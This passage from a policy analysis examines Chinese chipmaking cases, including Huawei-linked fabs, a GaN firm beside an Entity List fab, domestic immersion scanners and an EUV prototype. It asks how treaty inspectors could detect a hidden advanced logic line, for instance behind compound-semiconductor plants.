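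More reports followed in July 2026. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a state-backed 300 mm memory plant in Shenzhen, planned with the memory maker SwaySure. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust* relays a claim that the partnership would effectively give Huawei control of at least 11 fabs, which Huawei denies. These stories partly draw on one another, so the repeated figure of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems.

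All of these were declared as silicon fabs. Their buildings are large and visible in publicly available satellite photographs, so a treaty body would have found them without knowing who owned them. But an inspectorate could not have determined their output from photographs. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei figure of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers for all of China, presumably a month. SemiAnalysis's conservative estimate for SMIC alone was 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Part of the difference may be between capacity and actual output. Even so, the gap of 25,000 wafers is about 40 times the size of a 600-wafer hidden line, although SMIC is a listed company with publicly known addresses.

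### The GaN company across the street

One case does involve a III-V company. Pengjin High-Tech, a GaN start-up in Shenzhen, was building a cleanroom in 2024 across the street from Pengxinwei (PXW), an advanced logic maker on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count both as part of Huawei's network. Pengjin was not on the list at the time, so it could import nearly all Western chip-making tools, including some that matter for 7 nm logic. They suspected that these tools would end up at PXW but, as with the wafer bridge, showed only that this was possible.

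In their account, the GaN company is useful because it can buy equipment. Nobody suggests that Pengjin would make logic alongside its GaN reactors, and its building would not need to house a logic line. This kind of cover suits compound semiconductor firms better than hiding a logic line in their plants, because the firm needs only a plausible order book. The team also warns that a tool can go to a warehouse first and move to any fab later.

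A treaty body could check this more easily than a customs service can. It could record the serial number of each major tool at delivery and check a year later that the tool is where the buyer said it would be. SemiAnalysis recommends repeating such checks, since a single visit at installation proves little about later use. The draft agreement's use-based definition of equipment would have to change first, because Pengjin's declared use would have been GaN.

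### Scanners made at home

An inspectorate that relies on ASML's sales records to find immersion scanners would miss any that a country makes for itself. In July 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters story, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, which reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making these scanners. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital but no website, and it has made no public statements about its work. Reuters linked it to the scanner start-up Yuliangsheng through company and recruitment records that give both firms the same address.

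The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares five a year with ASML's 130. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that a handful of machines is far from high-volume manufacturing, where accuracy, speed and reliability all matter.

Scanner speed matters much less on a hidden line. A scanner a quarter as fast as ASML's latest could expose about 1,500 wafers a day, enough for about 560 wafers of 7 nm logic a month at 80 masks each. Accuracy is an obstacle, though, because multiple patterning at 7 nm needs overlay of a few nanometres. American Affairs reports that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine early in 2026, probably for 28 nm.

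The best single test for a cover plant is therefore weaker in a country with its own scanner maker. At these volumes, though, inspectors could count every scanner at the factory that makes it, and they may also be able to count lenses. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese scanner uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If that is right, Zeiss's records and the trade in second-hand ASML machines would put a limit on how many scanners China could build this way.

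### The EUV prototype

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the most thoroughly hidden case on record. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It nearly filled a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had made no working chips.

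The team included former ASML engineers, and some recruits received identity cards in false names. Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort, kept its chip teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying parts, and some components came from older ASML machines. Asking for the previous employers of everyone with a pass is a good check at a suspect plant, but it fails for passes issued under false names unless inspectors can also verify identities.

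Reuters reported a government target of 2028 for working chips, though insiders it quoted thought 2030 more realistic. American Affairs is cautious about the account because industry observers had seen no independent proof of it. It also doubts that any of the salvaged parts were made for EUV, because China had no spare EUV machine to take apart. An older scanner can supply wafer handling and precision stages, but not EUV mirrors.

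Later news has added little about the machine itself. In August 2026 James still described a prototype that had not made chips. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the light source performed far below commercial needs, and the experts Jo consulted doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade.

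No report places the EUV prototype in an LED, III-V or SiC plant, or in any working chip plant, and a hidden 7 nm line would not need an EUV machine. The case is more useful as evidence about detection, because a project involving thousands of engineers stayed out of the news for years and became public because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

### Owner, purpose, tool or building

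| Case | What was obscured | Apparent business | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's joined fabs | how far the two share tools | silicon logic | analysts' study of the site and the rules |
| Ascend chips from TSMC | the real customer | another company's chip orders | analysts' investigation |
| Fabs linked to Huawei | the owner | silicon logic and memory | an industry group, the press, satellite images |
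| Pengjin | possibly the final user of its tools | GaN devices | satellite images |
| Aishengna | the toolmaker and its product | none published | an unnamed source, then company records |
| EUV prototype | the tool, the staff and the purpose | a closed laboratory | people with knowledge of the project |

None of these cases involves a logic line hidden in a plant that declared some other product, and the only compound semiconductor firm appears as a possible buyer. This is weak evidence against the idea that compound semiconductor plants are natural cover. The people involved were getting around export rules, which let a silicon fab buy most tools by declaring an older node, so they had no reason to use an LED plant. A treaty requiring inspection of every silicon fab would give them a reason to. The table also includes only cases that were discovered, so a line that stayed hidden in a laser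 plant would be missing from it.

### Companies that make both

Many firms run both silicon and compound lines with no intention of using one as cover for the other. Semiconductor Today's *Global spread* (2024) reproduces TrendForce's list of companies planning 200 mm SiC plants. Ten of the twelve entries also make silicon chips, the exceptions being Wolfspeed and a new Thai venture. A register that flagged every mixed company would therefore flag most of the SiC industry. Mixed companies differ in how good their silicon is and how close the two lines are.

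| Company | Compound devices | Silicon | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silan, China | LEDs and SiC switches | power and analogue chips, up to 300 mm | both in Xiamen, with more silicon in Hangzhou |
| UNT, China | SiC switches | power switches, sensors and analogue chips, up to 300 mm | both in Shaoxing |
| Infineon, Germany | SiC and GaN switches | power chips, 300 mm | both in Villach |
| STMicroelectronics, Switzerland | SiC switches | logic down to 28 nm and finer, 300 mm | SiC in Catania, advanced logic in Crolles, France |
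| VIS, Taiwan | GaN, and SiC with its partner EPISIL | foundry work, 200 mm, with 300 mm planned | compound work in Taiwan, 300 mm in Singapore |

Silan launched a project for a 200 mm SiC line in Xiamen in June 2024, with a planned investment of 12 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion). Its first phase targeted 20,000 wafers a year, or under 1,700 a month, a small output compared with that of a commercial 300 mm silicon fab. United Nova Technology (UNT) finished its first engineering batch of 200 mm SiC wafers in Shaoxing in April 2024 and expected mass production in 2025. SMIC helped found UNT in 2018. The connection is public and ordinary, and an inspector would note such a link to a logic company for any power-device maker.

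For Silan and UNT, as for Infineon at Villach, the silicon line matters more to an inspector than the compound semiconductor line. But neither Chinese company has much reason to own many immersion scanners for its power and analogue chips, and without those scanners a 300 mm line falls well short of 28 nm.

### Both kinds of line on one campus

A campus with both kinds of line removes several of an inspector's indirect clues. A log of gallium readings, standard silicon wafers, a second set of wet benches, and integration engineers on the payroll all have ordinary explanations there. Comparing wafer purchases with gas and electricity use also works less well when the two factories share pipes and a substation.

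Inspectors can still use the direct checks of counting scanners, matching photomasks to products and accounting for the wafers that enter and leave. If they treat the whole campus as one plant, its best scanner determines the finest logic it could make, whichever building that scanner is in. A mixed campus is thus harder to judge than any pure LED, laser or SiC plant. A 28 nm foundry is harder still, since its declared work already uses everything a hidden line would need.

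The difficult case is Shenzhen, where the neighbours are separate companies. Inspectors with a right to enter PXW might have none to enter Pengjin, and each company could truthfully declare only what stood on its own plot. The Additional Protocols addressed a similar problem at nuclear sites by extending declarations to neighbouring facilities. A chip treaty could define a site to include adjoining plots, whoever owns them, and any building connected by a bridge, a tunnel or a regular shuttle of wafer boxes. This definition would still miss companies whose lines are on opposite sides of a city, as at many large firms, and there inspectors would have to rely on the serial numbers on the tools.
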